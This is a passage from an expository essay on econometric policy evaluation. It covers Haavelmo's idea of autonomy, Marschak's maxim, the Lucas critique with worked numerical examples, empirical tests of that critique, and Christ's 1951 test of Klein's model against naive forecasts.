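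To make this prediction, economists must have identified the demand and supply curves, for example through rainfall and other outside influences that shift one curve at a time, and they must be able to connect the new policy to something that has varied before. They make this connection by assuming that buyers treat a price of 12 the same way whether a tax or a bad harvest has raised it. That is plausible when the shelf price includes the tax, but less so when shoppers learn of the tax only at the till. According to Wold, Koopmans called a relation autonomous if one can move it from one model to another. The economists do this with the demand curve when they move it from a market without a tax to one with a tax.

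Heckman stresses that knowing the structure doesn't help without such a connection. Suppose taxes have always been certain and a government starts to set them at random. If people have never faced that kind of uncertainty, past data contain nothing like their response to it. Todd and Wolpin (2023) likewise call invariance of structure critical for evaluating a programme before it is introduced. Once a programme exists, evaluators can instead compare people with and without it.

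Even predicting the effects of a new policy may not require knowing the whole economic structure. How much is needed depends on the policy. In a constructed example, a firm is the only seller of its product and has recorded only its output q and its profit, which has always been 8q − q². Two accounts of the firm fit these records exactly. In one, buyers will pay a price of p = 10 − q and each unit costs 2 to make, so profit is (10 − q)q − 2q = 8q − q². In the other, the price is p = 12 − q and each unit costs 4, so profit is (12 − q)q − 4q, which is also 8q − q².

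| | p = 10 − q, unit cost 2 | p = 12 − q, unit cost 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best output with no tax | 4 | 4 |
| Best output with a tax of 2 per unit | 3 | 3 |
| Best output with a 25% tax on revenue | 3.67 | 3.33 |
| What the government collects from the revenue tax | 5.81 | 7.22 |

Suppose the government introduces a tax of 2 on each unit. Without knowing which account is true, the firm can subtract 2q from its recorded profit to get 6q − q², which is highest at q = 3. But if the tax is 25 percent of revenue, the firm keeps only three quarters of what buyers pay and still bears all its costs. On the first account, its profit is 0.75(10 − q)q − 2q, which is highest at q = 3.67. On the second, its profit is 0.75(12 − q)q − 4q, which is highest at q = 3.33.

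If demand is p = a − bq and the unit cost is c, profit before tax is (a − c)q − bq². The records are enough to work out that a − c = 8 and b = 1, but not to find a or c separately. With a tax of t per unit, the best output is (a − c − t)/2b, which can be calculated from the records. With the revenue tax of 25 percent, it is (a − c − c/3)/2b. The revenue tax affects the firm's decision in the same way as a unit tax equal to a third of its unit cost, so the firm has to know that cost. A single observed price would be enough to find it, since at an output of 4 the price is 6 on the first account and 8 on the second.

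How much the missing information matters also depends on who is deciding. If the firm picks 3.33 when 3.67 is best, or the reverse, it loses only about 1 percent of its profit. The government has more reason to care, because it would collect nearly a quarter more on the second account than on the first. Marschak argued more generally that different decisions about the same market require different parameters. To work out how a government-set price would affect consumers' welfare, for example, economists need the demand curve but not the supply curve. Some decisions require only the ratio of two parameters.

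Heckman later gave the name "Marschak's maxim" to this advice that economists should find only the combination of parameters that the policy question requires. Following it saves a lot of work and, more importantly, lets economists make fewer assumptions. An economist who wants to know the effect of the unit tax needn't defend any view about the firm's costs. But the economist has to know the question in advance. If the minister switches from a unit tax to a revenue tax halfway through the study, an economist who measured only a − c and b needs more data.

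The maxim still requires invariance. Even the unit tax calculation assumes that the tax doesn't change what buyers will pay or what each unit costs to make. If a rival enters the market at the same time, the old profit curve no longer applies.

The profit curve is also an exception to Haavelmo's claim that a confluent relation like this one can never be more autonomous than the relations behind it. If inflation raises both the unit cost and the price that buyers will pay by 2, the demand equation and the cost figure both become wrong, but the profit curve stays the same. A combined relationship can outlast its parts when the changes in them offset each other, so economists can't assume that a more detailed model will hold up better.

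### Relationships that hold over a limited range

The philosopher James Woodward built an account of causation on the idea that Haavelmo used, most fully in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. In his view, a generalisation that links X to Y describes a causal relationship if it would continue to hold under at least some interventions that change X, though not necessarily under all of them or in all circumstances. For example, a spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far someone stretches it, until they stretch it too far and it deforms. Woodward counts this rule as causal despite its limited range.

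The throttle relationship passes this test because pressing the pedal changes the speed as expected. The bankers' equation fails because it no longer holds when somebody changes the interest rate independently of the rule. Woodward's account thus distinguishes two kinds of stability that the word "autonomy" covers, which are whether a relationship holds when someone changes its own variables and whether it holds when the background changes. A policymaker needs the first kind to have any effect, and enough of the second for the effect to be the same as before.

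A demand curve of Haavelmo's is a good test of the idea, because it contains a relationship that works only for small changes. He assumed that what people buy depends on the price of a good relative to the cost of living, and on their income. To leave income aside and put in some numbers, let purchases be

x = 20 − 10p/C,

where p is the price of the good and C is the cost of living, and both start at 1. People then buy 10 units. For small changes, a straight-line equation gives almost the same answers:

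x = 10 − 10p + 10C.

If the price rises by 5 percent and the cost of living by 2 percent, the true equation gives purchases of 9.71 units and the straight line gives 9.70. No ordinary data set would show the difference. But if a large inflation triples the price and doubles the cost of living, the true equation gives purchases of 5 units and the straight line gives 0.

By Woodward's standard, the straight line describes a causal relationship within its range. That seems right, since a shopkeeper who used it to set prices in normal times would do well. But a policymaker learns little from hearing that a relationship is causal without also knowing whether the planned change falls within its range. Data from normal times can't show where the range ends, because both equations fit them. In this example, the economist would have to know that buyers care about relative prices, which is a theory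 about how people choose.

Haavelmo showed that an economist who chooses between equations by goodness of fit can choose the wrong one. If prices, incomes and the cost of living have all followed smooth paths over time, another equation may fit the records even better than the straight-line approximation to the demand curve. This equation has the same form but different coefficients, and it isn't a demand curve. It fails as soon as prices and incomes take a different path, even if the changes are small.

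Koopmans noted the same limit in his farm market example, where the straight-line effect of rainfall on supply could hold only over a certain range of rainfall. Heckman observes that Marschak avoided the problem by assuming that demand and supply are straight lines throughout, so that a few observations determine them everywhere. Without this assumption, economists need past prices that cover the range the policy will produce. In the constructed market with the 20 percent tax, buyers end up paying 12. If bad harvests have pushed the price that high before, the prediction relies only on observed behaviour. If the price has never been above 11.50, the prediction between 11.50 and 12 depends on the assumption that the line stays straight.

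### Is anything in economics invariant?

A sceptic could accept all of this and reply that economists have no invariant relationships. Syll argues in *The main reason why almost all econometric models are wrong* that economists must examine their assumptions closely to show that a model's mechanisms stay the same when they "export" them to the real economy.

Evidence up to the end of the twentieth century gives the sceptic considerable support. Heckman, who is sympathetic to structural models, wrote in 1999 that economists had found few stable structural parameters, either in data on whole economies or in data on individual people and firms. Economists kept refitting the large national models that grew out of the Cowles Commission's work over short periods because their coefficients drifted, and naive models often forecast better. Heckman thought the Cowles group had inadvertently made a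 powerful argument against planning an economy on such evidence by showing how much a planner would need to know.

Haavelmo thought no one could prove in advance whether stable relationships exist in economics, and he wanted economists to find out by trying. But he described an economy in which the search would be hopeless. A very large number of factors could each have a big effect, and each would stay constant most of the time but occasionally change a lot. Some important factor would nearly always be changing, so any equation with only a few factors would soon fail. Haavelmo thought real economies are different, because economists who try to list the important factors soon run out of ideas, and many of the factors they list turn out to have had no actual influence.

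This is a weak reason for optimism. Haavelmo's distinction implies that a factor may have had no factual influence only because it hasn't moved yet, and such factors are the easiest to leave off a list. The oil shocks of the 1970s look much like the occasional large movements in his hopeless economy. Heckman considers it certain that the supply shocks of that decade upset the fitted models, but he thinks the evidence is mixed at best that policy changes did.

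That finding also limits what the sceptic can conclude. If equations broke mainly because of oil prices, their failure doesn't show that a change of policy would have broken them. Using the equations only for forecasting wouldn't avoid the problem, since an equation that an oil shock has broken no longer forecasts well.

The strongest form of the objection, that no relationship survives any intervention, is hard to believe, because it implies that a shopkeeper cannot expect a lower price to bring in more customers. Policy advice only requires that a relationship hold under the change being considered, and closely enough for the decision. Suppose that in the constructed example the unit tax of 2 unexpectedly comes with a small rise in demand, so that buyers will pay 0.2 more for any given output. The best output is then 3.1, but the advice to produce 3 is still good, because a firm that follows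 it loses only about a tenth of 1 percent of its profit.

The objection is much stronger against ambitious uses of a model. A larger reform is more likely to take prices and incomes outside the range that economists have observed, and a more novel one is harder to connect to anything that has varied before. A model of the whole economy also needs many relationships to hold at once. Advisers who recommend such a reform should be able to say which relationships they expect to survive it and what evidence they have from times when conditions changed. A close fit during a quiet period is weak evidence that a relationship will survive, and so is the fact that the equations came from economic theory.

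Qin (2014) argues in *Inextricability of Autonomy and Confluence in Econometrics* that textbooks lost sight of this last point. They no longer use Frisch's two terms, and she connects this with the habit of treating any model derived from theory as the correct structural model. Hoover (2012) finds in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought* that economists largely neglected autonomy for two decades after Marschak's 1953 chapter. It became a major concern again only in 1976, when Robert Lucas argued that a change of policy also changes what people expect.

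## The Lucas critique

*Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) recounts that in 1973 a conference organiser asked Robert Lucas to survey the evidence on the Phillips curve. Lucas instead questioned whether economists could use the large models of the day to compare policies at all. His paper, published in 1976 as *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, reduced the argument to a syllogism. The equations of an econometric model describe the best decisions that people and firms can make in their circumstances. Those decisions depend on the pattern that prices, taxes and other conditions follow over time. A change of policy alters that pattern, and so alters the equations.

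Lucas said little in the paper was new. Marschak had already written about policies that change the structure of the economy, but he thought very few policies would do so. Lucas gave a reason to expect such changes whenever people care about the future, as they nearly always do.

The method he attacked describes the economy with an equation of the form

y′ = F(y, x, θ, ε).

Here y is the state of the economy in one period, such as output and inflation, and y′ is its state in the next. The variables in x are set outside the model and include policy instruments, and ε stands for random shocks. The numbers in θ describe behaviour, such as how much of an extra dollar households spend. To evaluate a policy, an economist puts its planned values into x, keeps θ as estimated from past data, and calculates the resulting values of y.

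Lucas objected that households and firms can't make sensible decisions without some view of what x will be in future. Their view is therefore built into θ, and an economist who keeps θ fixed assumes that they will go on expecting the old policy after the government has adopted a new one. He proposed a pair of equations instead:

x = G(y, λ, η) and y′ = F(y, x, θ(λ), ε).

The first equation is the policy rule. The numbers in λ specify the rule, such as how far the central bank raises its interest rate when inflation rises by a point, and η stands for random departures from it. θ, which describes behaviour, is now written θ(λ) because it depends on the rule. A change in λ changes both the values of x that people face and how they respond to any given x. Keeping θ fixed captures only the first effect.

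Lucas's simplest example is household spending. He used a theory of Friedman's in which households spend in proportion to their permanent income, which is roughly the steady income that would be worth as much as the income they expect to receive. Suppose a household spends all of its permanent income and values a dollar next year at 95 cents today. It has learned from experience that when it earns an extra dollar one year, it can expect to earn 40 cents more in each later year. It will then spend 43 cents of the extra dollar that year. An economist who watches this household for long enough will estimate the 43 cents correctly and forecast its spending well.

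If the government announces a permanent payment of a dollar a year, the household spends the whole dollar from the start, but the economist's equation, despite its good record, predicts 43 cents. If the government instead announces a single payment of a dollar, the household spends 5 cents in the first year, and the equation still predicts 43. For the permanent payment, the error shrinks as the new income enters the household's history, but Lucas showed that it never disappears if the payment keeps growing.

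### Good forecasts from drifting equations

Lucas acknowledged the "unquestioned success of the forecasters" and expected further improvement. But he argued that the features that made the models successful at forecasting "are unrelated to quantitative policy evaluation", and that simulations with these models could give no useful information about alternative policies.

If θ really is fixed, accurate short-term forecasts mean that the shocks are small, so a long simulation under a different policy should be accurate too. Lucas pointed out that forecasters didn't work as if θ were fixed. They made almost no use of data from before 1947, although years of depression and war should have been especially informative about extreme conditions. They refitted their equations often, and when an equation's forecasts were too high for several periods, they lowered its intercept by the average error.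 Lucas thought this was good forecasting practice, but it didn't follow the theory behind the policy simulations.

He described the practice with a model by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott, in which each number in θ equals its value in the previous period plus a random change. Suppose the share of extra income that households spend typically moves by 0.02 in a quarter. A forecaster who keeps re-estimating it will be wrong by about 0.02 when looking one quarter ahead. But the uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of quarters, reaching 0.2 after 25 years and 0.4 after a century. Because it grows without limit, a simulation of the economy's long-run behaviour has infinite variance, even though the quarterly forecasts remain good. Those forecasts rely on correcting the equations as new data come in, which is impossible for a policy that has not been adopted, because there are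 no data on its effects.

Random drift would make long simulations worthless even if policy never changed. Lucas also claimed that part of the drift isn't random, because people adapt to changes in policy and in other conditions they try to predict. He accepted that new technology causes drift too. He rejected the common fallback of looking only a few quarters ahead in the hope that behaviour changes slowly. An explicitly temporary income tax surcharge would change spending habits at once, as the single payment did in the example above.

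### A tax credit that firms expect to end

Lucas's second example, the investment tax credit, shows how large the error can be. The credit lets a firm subtract part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. In 1967 Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated the effects of such measures by treating every tax change as permanent. Lucas replied that a government fighting a recession wants firms to see the credit as temporary, so that they buy now rather than later.

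Lucas used a cost of funds of r = 0.14 and assumed that equipment loses a share δ = 0.15 of its value each year. This example uses the same figures but leaves out the tax on profits, which scales all the effects below equally. A firm that buys a $100 machine without a tax credit has tied up $114 by the end of the year, counting the cost of funds, and owns equipment worth $85, so holding the machine for the year has cost it $29.

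With a permanent credit of 10 percent, the machine costs $90. But it is worth only $76.50 at the end of the year, because anyone can buy a new one at the same discount. The cost of holding it is $102.60 less $76.50, or $26.10, so the credit saves the firm only $2.90. If the credit lasts only this year, the used machine is worth the full $85 and the cost falls to $17.60.

Expectations also matter in years without a credit. A firm that thinks a credit may arrive next year knows that it would reduce the value of a machine bought today, which is a reason to wait. Let q be the chance that an absent credit appears next year and p the chance that a present one continues. Switching the credit on then lowers the cost of holding equipment by the rate of the credit times

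1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ).

In Lucas's model, the amount of extra equipment firms want is proportional to this expression. The table applies it to the $100 machine and the 10 percent credit.

| What firms expect | Yearly cost, credit off | Yearly cost, credit on | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit hardly ever introduced, then permanent (q = 0, p = 1) | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 |
| Credit off for five years on average, then on for one (q = 0.2, p = 0) | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 |
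| Credit frequent but always temporary (q = 1, p = 0) | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 |

The frequent, temporary credit has about 7 times the effect of the permanent one, and the one-year credit that follows about five years without one has about 4.5 times the effect. An economist who assumed that firms regard every credit as permanent would miss most of the effect in both cases.

Lucas offered these multiples as orders of magnitude. They assume that firms reach the stock of equipment they want within a year, and he thought a more realistic delay would probably make the multiples somewhat smaller. They also compare years with and without the credit under a rule that firms already understand, so they do not measure the effect of introducing the rule. He doubted that anyone could assess the actual American credit of 1962 accurately, because it was new and nobody knew what firms had expected. Still,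 ignoring expectations made the credit look too weak, so the critique is not an argument that government policy has no effect.

### Why the slope of the Phillips curve depends on policy

For the Phillips curve, Lucas imagined sellers in many separate markets. Each seller sees the price of its own product but not the general price level. Sellers want to supply more when their own price has risen relative to others, but not when all prices have risen together. When a price is higher than expected, they can't tell which has happened, so they treat a fraction w of the surprise as a relative change:

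w = τ²/(τ² + σ²),

where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of unexpected movements in the general price level. Across all markets the relative changes cancel out, which leaves

output = normal output + wb × (inflation − expected inflation),

where b measures how strongly sellers respond to a relative price.

As in Friedman's account, higher average inflation raises expected inflation equally and leaves output at its normal level. In Lucas's version, the slope of the curve also depends on policy. If τ² is 3 and σ² is 1, sellers treat three quarters of a surprise as a change in relative prices. If an erratic policy raises σ² to 9, they treat only a quarter of it that way, and output responds a third as much to the same surprise. If a government keeps surprising people to exploit the curve, a surprise of a given size will come to raise output by less.

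The derivation also undermines a standard test of Friedman's claim that permanently higher inflation does not raise output. Economists had run simulations of this kind on most of the major econometric models, and the results uniformly contradicted him. Suppose that wb is 1 and that people correctly expect inflation to be a constant plus half of last year's inflation. In the data, output then rises by 1 percent for each point of inflation this year and falls by 0.5 percent for each point last year. The sum of the two coefficients implies that a permanent extra point of inflation raises output by 0.5 percent. In the model the true gain is zero, because a policy of higher inflation also raises the constant in people's expectations. The simulations were therefore not evidence against Friedman, however well the equations fitted the data.

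### Do people notice and adapt?

The syllogism doesn't show how much behaviour will change. People may not notice a new policy, or it may differ too little from the old one to matter. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, therefore treat the critique as a hypothesis that economists have to test for each model.

For a long time, tests of the Lucas critique found little support for it. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected the articles in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. A common test is to find a time when the policy process changed and check whether an equation for private behaviour changed with it. If the equation stays the same, economists call the policy variable super exogenous, and the critique doesn't apply to that equation. Ericsson and Irons found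 this for British money demand. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), a later quantitative review, found that support for the critique disappeared once it discounted models with questionable specifications.

There was some evidence on the other side. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith used British data from 1857 to 1987 and American data from 1892 to 1987, and found sizeable shifts in wage equations when the behaviour of inflation changed. The two largest shifts came with the abandonment of the gold standard in 1914 and the collapse of the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates in the early 1970s. These changes of regime were much bigger than those in most other studies. But the first came at the start of the First World War and the second close to a jump in oil prices, so policy may not have been the only cause.

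A test that finds no change is informative only if it would have detected a change had one occurred. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) checked the test for super exogeneity with an artificial economy built so that the critique is quantitatively important, and concluded that the test can't detect it in small samples. In a companion paper, *Monetary Policy Analysis in Backward-Looking Models*, Lindé found that the coefficients of a typical model without explicit expectations shifted considerably when the policy rule in such an economy changed.

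Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found a reason for the tests' weakness. They simulated an economy in which the central bank starts to respond much more strongly to inflation, as the Federal Reserve did around 1980, while everything else stays the same. The usual test detected a change in the inflation equation in only 9 percent of the simulated histories, when chance alone would produce 5 percent. The test assumes that the size of the equation's random errors is constant, but the new policy also made them smaller. A corrected test detected the change in 45 percent of the histories, and in 78 percent when each period was 150 quarters long. For output, it detected the change in only 17 percent of the histories in the basic case.

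Lubik and Surico applied their corrected tests to actual American data from 1960 to 2005 and found breaks that the usual test had missed. They dated the break in the interest rate equation to 1980, the one in inflation to 1981 and the one in output to 1983. This is the order one would expect from the critique, but a test for a break can't identify its cause.

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, explained the earlier results differently. He thought that behaviour responds to the policy rule, but that the actual changes in American policy were too small to move it much. One of his models includes an equation for the output gap, the difference between actual output and the level the economy can sustain. Suppose the central bank raises its response to inflation from 1.1 to 2.5 and its response to the output gap from 0.5 to 1, about the size of the changes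 economists have estimated. By his formula, the coefficient on last quarter's gap falls from 0.92 to 0.88 if people are moderately forward-looking, and from 0.65 to 0.37 if they are extremely forward-looking. Rudebusch considered the moderate case closer to the evidence. He also objected that Lindé's artificial economy reproduces the movements of real economies poorly.

Much of this disagreement depends on how the Federal Reserve behaved before 1980. In Lubik and Surico's simulation, it raised interest rates by only 0.4 points for each point of inflation. When people then expect more inflation, borrowing becomes cheaper after allowing for inflation, and the extra spending can produce the inflation they expected. Raising the response to 1.5 points rules this out and changes the economy a great deal. Rudebusch kept the response above 1 throughout, so his simulations don't include this change.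 When Lubik and Surico tried a change from 1.5 to 2.5, their corrected test found a shift in the inflation equation in only 23 percent of the simulated histories.

The failure to find support for the critique in the data is therefore weaker evidence against it than Ericsson and Irons supposed. It is still reasonable to believe that many ordinary changes in American monetary policy altered private behaviour only slightly. We can infer little from either conclusion about a reform on the scale of leaving the gold standard.

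### Are tastes and technology more stable?

Lucas's followers proposed to estimate deep parameters, which are numbers that policy shouldn't affect, such as how patient households are and how much output firms get from their equipment. An economist can use these to work out what people would decide under any policy rule, usually by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's expectations match the probabilities implied by the model. This programme led to dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which describe the whole economy through the decisions of forward-looking households and firms.

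Estrella and Fuhrer tested whether small models of this kind were more stable. They used American data from 1966 to 1997 and allowed for the Federal Reserve's 1979 change in policy. In their backward-looking model, inflation and output depend on past values. The forward-looking model had the same policy rule, but its equations for inflation and output came from theories of optimising firms and households.

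The tests found stronger evidence of instability in the forward-looking model, the reverse of what the critique suggests. If nothing had changed, shifts as large as those in the backward-looking model's coefficients would occur by chance 35 percent of the time. The probability was less than one in a trillion for the simple forward-looking model and 0.15 percent for a version that allowed for persistent shocks. Estrella and Fuhrer also fitted the models to data up to 1979 and used them to predict inflation one quarter ahead in later years. The correlation between predicted and actual inflation was 0.93 for the backward-looking model, 0.64 for the forward-looking model with persistent shocks and −0.90 for the simple forward-looking model.

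These tests have weaknesses. The simple forward-looking model failed only because average inflation and output had shifted, and it fitted so badly that a change in its other coefficients would have been hard to detect. When Estrella and Fuhrer let the data choose the date of the break, the backward-looking model also failed, though less clearly. Lubik and Surico count the study among those whose tests were too weak to detect instability. But weak tests can't explain why the forward-looking models failed. Estrella and Fuhrer concluded only that deriving a model from theory doesn't guarantee its stability, not that the search for deep parameters was misguided.

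A parameter can fail to be invariant because it describes a decision that the economist has treated as fixed. In many DSGE models, a fixed share of firms, picked at random, can change their prices each quarter. If the share is 25 percent, a price lasts a year on average. A firm may tolerate this when inflation is 2 percent, but at 40 percent it would lose a lot of money by waiting. The share therefore depends on the central bank's policy, and Goutsmedt and colleagues note that critics constantly attack the assumption of a fixed share for this reason. In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (2007), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez let such parameters drift in a model of the American economy and found that the estimated frequency of price changes moved with inflation.

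Aggregating workers causes another problem, even if nobody's tastes change. Imagine 100 workers who could each earn $20 an hour before tax. Sixty will work if they take home at least $10 an hour, thirty need at least $14, and ten need at least $18. When the government cuts the tax rate from 40 to 25 percent, take-home pay rises by 25 percent, from $12 to $15, and employment rises by 50 percent, from 60 to 90. When it cuts the rate again, to 5 percent, take-home pay rises by 27 percent, to $19, but employment rises by only 11 percent, to 100. An economist who treats the group as one typical worker will find that each 1 percent rise in take-home pay raises employment by 2 percent in the first case and by about 0.4 percent in the second, and may conclude that tastes have changed.

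In *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and Policy (In)variance of DSGE Model Parameters* (2013), Yongsung Chang, Sun-Bin Kim and Frank Schorfheide simulated an economy of households that differ from one another and fitted a model with a single representative household to the data. The model's estimated taste and technology parameters changed when fiscal policy changed. The blog post *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) objects more generally that even demand curves and other microeconomic relationships are not invariant in pure theory.

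A defender of DSGE models can reply that their parameters, like any relationship used for policy, need only be stable enough for the policy change being studied. An explicit theory also makes it easier to see where a model may fail. For example, anyone who knows that a model holds fixed the share of firms changing their prices can tell that it is unsuitable for studying very high inflation.

### Can a new rule surprise rational people?

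Another objection applies the critique's reasoning to Lucas's own remedy. Lucas wanted economists to compare policy rules on the assumption that people understand the rule they live under. But people with rational expectations should also know that governments change their rules. They would allow for this in their decisions, so data from the old regime would reflect their beliefs about the new one.

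Without a credit, the $100 machine cost $29 a year to hold. Suppose firms think there is a 10 percent chance that the government will introduce a permanent 10 percent credit next year. They then expect the used machine to be worth $84.15 instead of $85, so holding it costs $29.85. An economist who assumes that these firms expect no credit ever will misread their behaviour. If the credit does arrive, the firms will already have allowed for it, much like the switches in Lucas's table.

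Rudebusch traces a version of this argument to Christopher Sims, who wrote in 1982 that it is unrealistic to study permanent changes in a policy rule. On this view, people assign probabilities to a range of possible rules, and an apparent change of rule is a draw from that range. Grossman reports in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon likewise showed that the method of Lucas and his co-author Thomas Sargent is vulnerable to the critique. If people foresee that λ may change, the economist's model omits part of the true rule, but if they think it can't change, they are mistaken and their expectations aren't rational.

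Grossman's solution is to model the policymaker as someone who also makes choices, given targets and constraints. The economist then studies what happens when the targets or constraints change. This is more consistent, and Grossman argues that it can improve forecasts, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants advice. An official asks what would happen if she chose differently, but if the model already explains her choice, she has less to decide. Grossman tries to keep a role for advice by including it in the model. Lubik and Surico raise a related doubt about DSGE models in general, since most of them simply impose a policy rule.

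One reply is that an economist can compare two rules without modelling a change from one to the other, by asking how an economy would behave if it had always had each rule. Nobody in either economy is surprised by a new rule, so the comparison is coherent. It is useful for choosing an arrangement meant to last, such as a central bank's mandate, but less useful for predicting the first years of a reform, when people are still learning about the new rule and may doubt that it will survive.

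Lucas partly conceded this. He wrote that if a government changes course through a series of unexplained decisions, people will learn of the change only gradually, and economists can't predict the response. He saw some hope of prediction when a change in rules is "fully discussed and understood." He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take them into their confidence.

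The size of the problem also depends on how likely the reform seemed beforehand. If firms had given the permanent credit a 1 percent chance, the cost of holding the machine would have been $29.09, and an economist who ignored the possibility would have been wrong by 9 cents. Treating a reform as unforeseen is a good approximation when almost nobody expected it, but a poor one for taxes that every new government changes.

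### What the critique does not require

*Lucas Critique* (Ljungqvist, 2018) defines the critique as a criticism of methods that do not account for how people's best decisions vary with policy. In this narrow sense, the critique is hard to dispute. If people's decisions depend on the policy they expect, and their expectations change when policy does, an equation estimated under one policy may fail under another.

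Lucas's conclusion that any change of policy will alter a model's structure goes further than this, because it doesn't specify by how much. In a passage that Rudebusch quotes, Lucas and Sargent later accepted that whether a particular model is structural is an empirical question. They and their followers still used the critique to support a much larger programme, in which macroeconomists would derive every relationship from the decisions of optimising individuals with rational expectations.

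The critique doesn't require rational expectations. Goutsmedt and colleagues point out that rational expectations are one possible solution to the problem, not a consequence of it. People who learn slowly from their mistakes would also change their behaviour under a new policy, and equations that ignored this would also fail. The critique applies unless people keep forming expectations in the same way whatever the government does. Estrella and Fuhrer mention this possibility as one reason a backward-looking model might be stable.

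Several economists whom Lucas had criticised acknowledged the problem but rejected his solution. Franco Modigliani told an interviewer that policy can change the structure of the economy and that he had "no objection of principle" to taking this into account, but he objected to assuming that everyone believes a particular theory of money. He could imagine people responding much more to news of a tax cut than to news of money supply growth.

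Lawrence Klein, who built some of the models that Lucas attacked, objected that economists were using the same data to generate people's expectations and to estimate how people act on them. He compared this to eating one's own tail. Klein wanted new information about how people actually form expectations. With good enough information, economists could estimate how behaviour depends on expected policy without assuming that people know the true model. But the information would have to show how expectations change when policy changes, because a record of expectations under the old policy would leave the original problem unsolved.

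The blog post *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) suggests a more modest response, in which economists keep their models but publish a range of outcomes based on how a policy might change the estimated coefficients. The author admits that this is messy and that policymakers might pay less attention to the results. Economists would also have to judge how far the coefficients could move, most obviously from theories of behaviour and earlier changes of regime. For the household that spends 43 cents of each extra dollar, a range from 5 cents to a dollar would cover both policies in the example. Knowing roughly whether the payment was permanent would narrow that range considerably.

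The critique also became tied to an explanation of what went wrong in the 1970s. Lucas and Sargent wrote in 1979 that the models of the late 1960s had implied that the United States could keep unemployment at 4 percent with inflation of 4 percent. The inflation of the 1970s came instead with the highest unemployment since the 1930s, and they called this "econometric failure on a grand scale". Goutsmedt and colleagues show that many Keynesian economists, including Klein and Alan Blinder, disputed this explanation but accepted that policy can change behaviour. Those positions are compatible, because the syllogism doesn't show how much expectations and oil prices each contributed to the inflation and unemployment.

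## What a good forecasting record says about a policy model

Lucas thought that success in short-term forecasting was no reason to rely on a model for policy advice. At a conference on business cycles in November 1949, economists had already disagreed about whether a government could use a model with a poor forecasting record to compare policies. The model, a large one of the American economy, had forecast no better than the assumption that nothing would change.

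### Klein's model against no change

Lawrence Klein had fitted the model to data from 1921 to 1941. It had 12 estimated equations, including ones for consumer spending, investment and rents, and three that held by definition. Andrew Marshall, a student at Chicago, checked it against data from 1946 and 1947 and found that several equations failed badly. The equation for consumer spending gave estimates about 15 percent too low in both years. Christ (1951), in *A Test of an Econometric Model for the United States, 1921-1947*, replaced or dropped the failed equations, re-estimated the rest with the two new years added and used the revised model to predict 1948.

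Christ first tested each equation separately. He put in the actual 1948 values of the other variables and checked whether the equation's error was larger than its past errors would suggest. Nine of the ten estimated equations passed, and the one for consumer spending failed. But the test was very lenient. One version of the wage equation passed even though it predicted a private wage bill of $24 billion, when the actual figure was $115 billion. Klein had estimated that an extra dollar of private income raised wages by 41 cents in the same year. With two more years of data, the estimate became a fall of $8.29, with a margin of error so wide that almost any outcome would have passed.

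The second test compared the whole model's predictions with those of two naive models. *Macroeconometric Modeling as a "Photographic Description of Reality"* (Pinzón Fuchs, 2016) credits the idea to Friedman, who attended the Cowles Commission's seminars, and the name to Marshall. The first model predicts that next year's value will equal this year's, and the second predicts that next year's change will equal this year's. Consumer spending was $86.5 billion in 1946 and $81.7 billion in 1947, so the naive predictions for 1948 were $81.7 billion and $76.9 billion.

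| 1948 | Actual | Christ's model | Same value as 1947 | Same change as in 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending, billions of 1934 dollars | 82.8 | 80.2 | 81.7 | 76.9 |
| Disposable income, billions of 1934 dollars | 79.9 | 70.9 | 78.2 | 66.4 |
| Private output, billions of 1934 dollars | 90.3 | 72.5 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Private wage bill, billions of current dollars | 114.7 | 107.6 | 104.7 | 117.9 |
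| Price index (1934 = 1) | 2.03 | 2.17 | 1.88 | 2.19 |

Each naive model forecast 7 of the 13 variables more accurately than Christ's model did. Christ also estimated the forecasting equations a second way, making more use of the restrictions that economic theory placed on the model. The resulting forecasts were worse. They were less accurate than the first naive model's in 15 of 21 comparisons and the second's in 13 of 21. The original version got the direction of change right for only 7 of the 13 variables. For example, it implied that disposable income would fall by 9 percent, but disposable income rose by 2 percent.

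The model generally predicted better than the no-change rule for variables that moved more than usual in 1948 and worse for those that moved less. This is partly automatic, since the rule does well when little changes. Christ saw no way to tell in advance which variables the model would predict better.

Klein criticized the test in his reply, because Christ's figures showed real output falling by more than 10 percent from 1946 to 1947, while every expert Klein had asked thought it had risen. When Christ tried approximate corrections to the data, the model's prediction of disposable income in 1948 rose from $70.9 billion to $86.1 billion. Geoffrey Moore, of the National Bureau of Economic Research, thought this sensitivity added to the impression that the model rested on a weak foundation.

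Klein also built a smaller system from the equations he found acceptable, and it beat each naive model on four of six variables. But he had given it the true price level for 1948, and its prediction of disposable income, $68 billion, was even further off than Christ's. Klein said that one year's results, whether from his example or from Christ's paper, meant practically nothing statistically. He was right, and the score of seven to six can't show which method forecasts better.

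### Can a naive model evaluate a policy?

Klein's defence did not mention policy, but Christ argued that a model might be worth having for policy even if it forecast no better than a naive rule. Pinzón Fuchs quotes his 1949 draft, which called the econometric model preferable "because it can predict consequences of alternative policy measures", while the naive model cannot. The published version says more cautiously that an econometric model "may be able to" predict such consequences, and that nobody knows how to tell rigorously in advance whether a particular model can.

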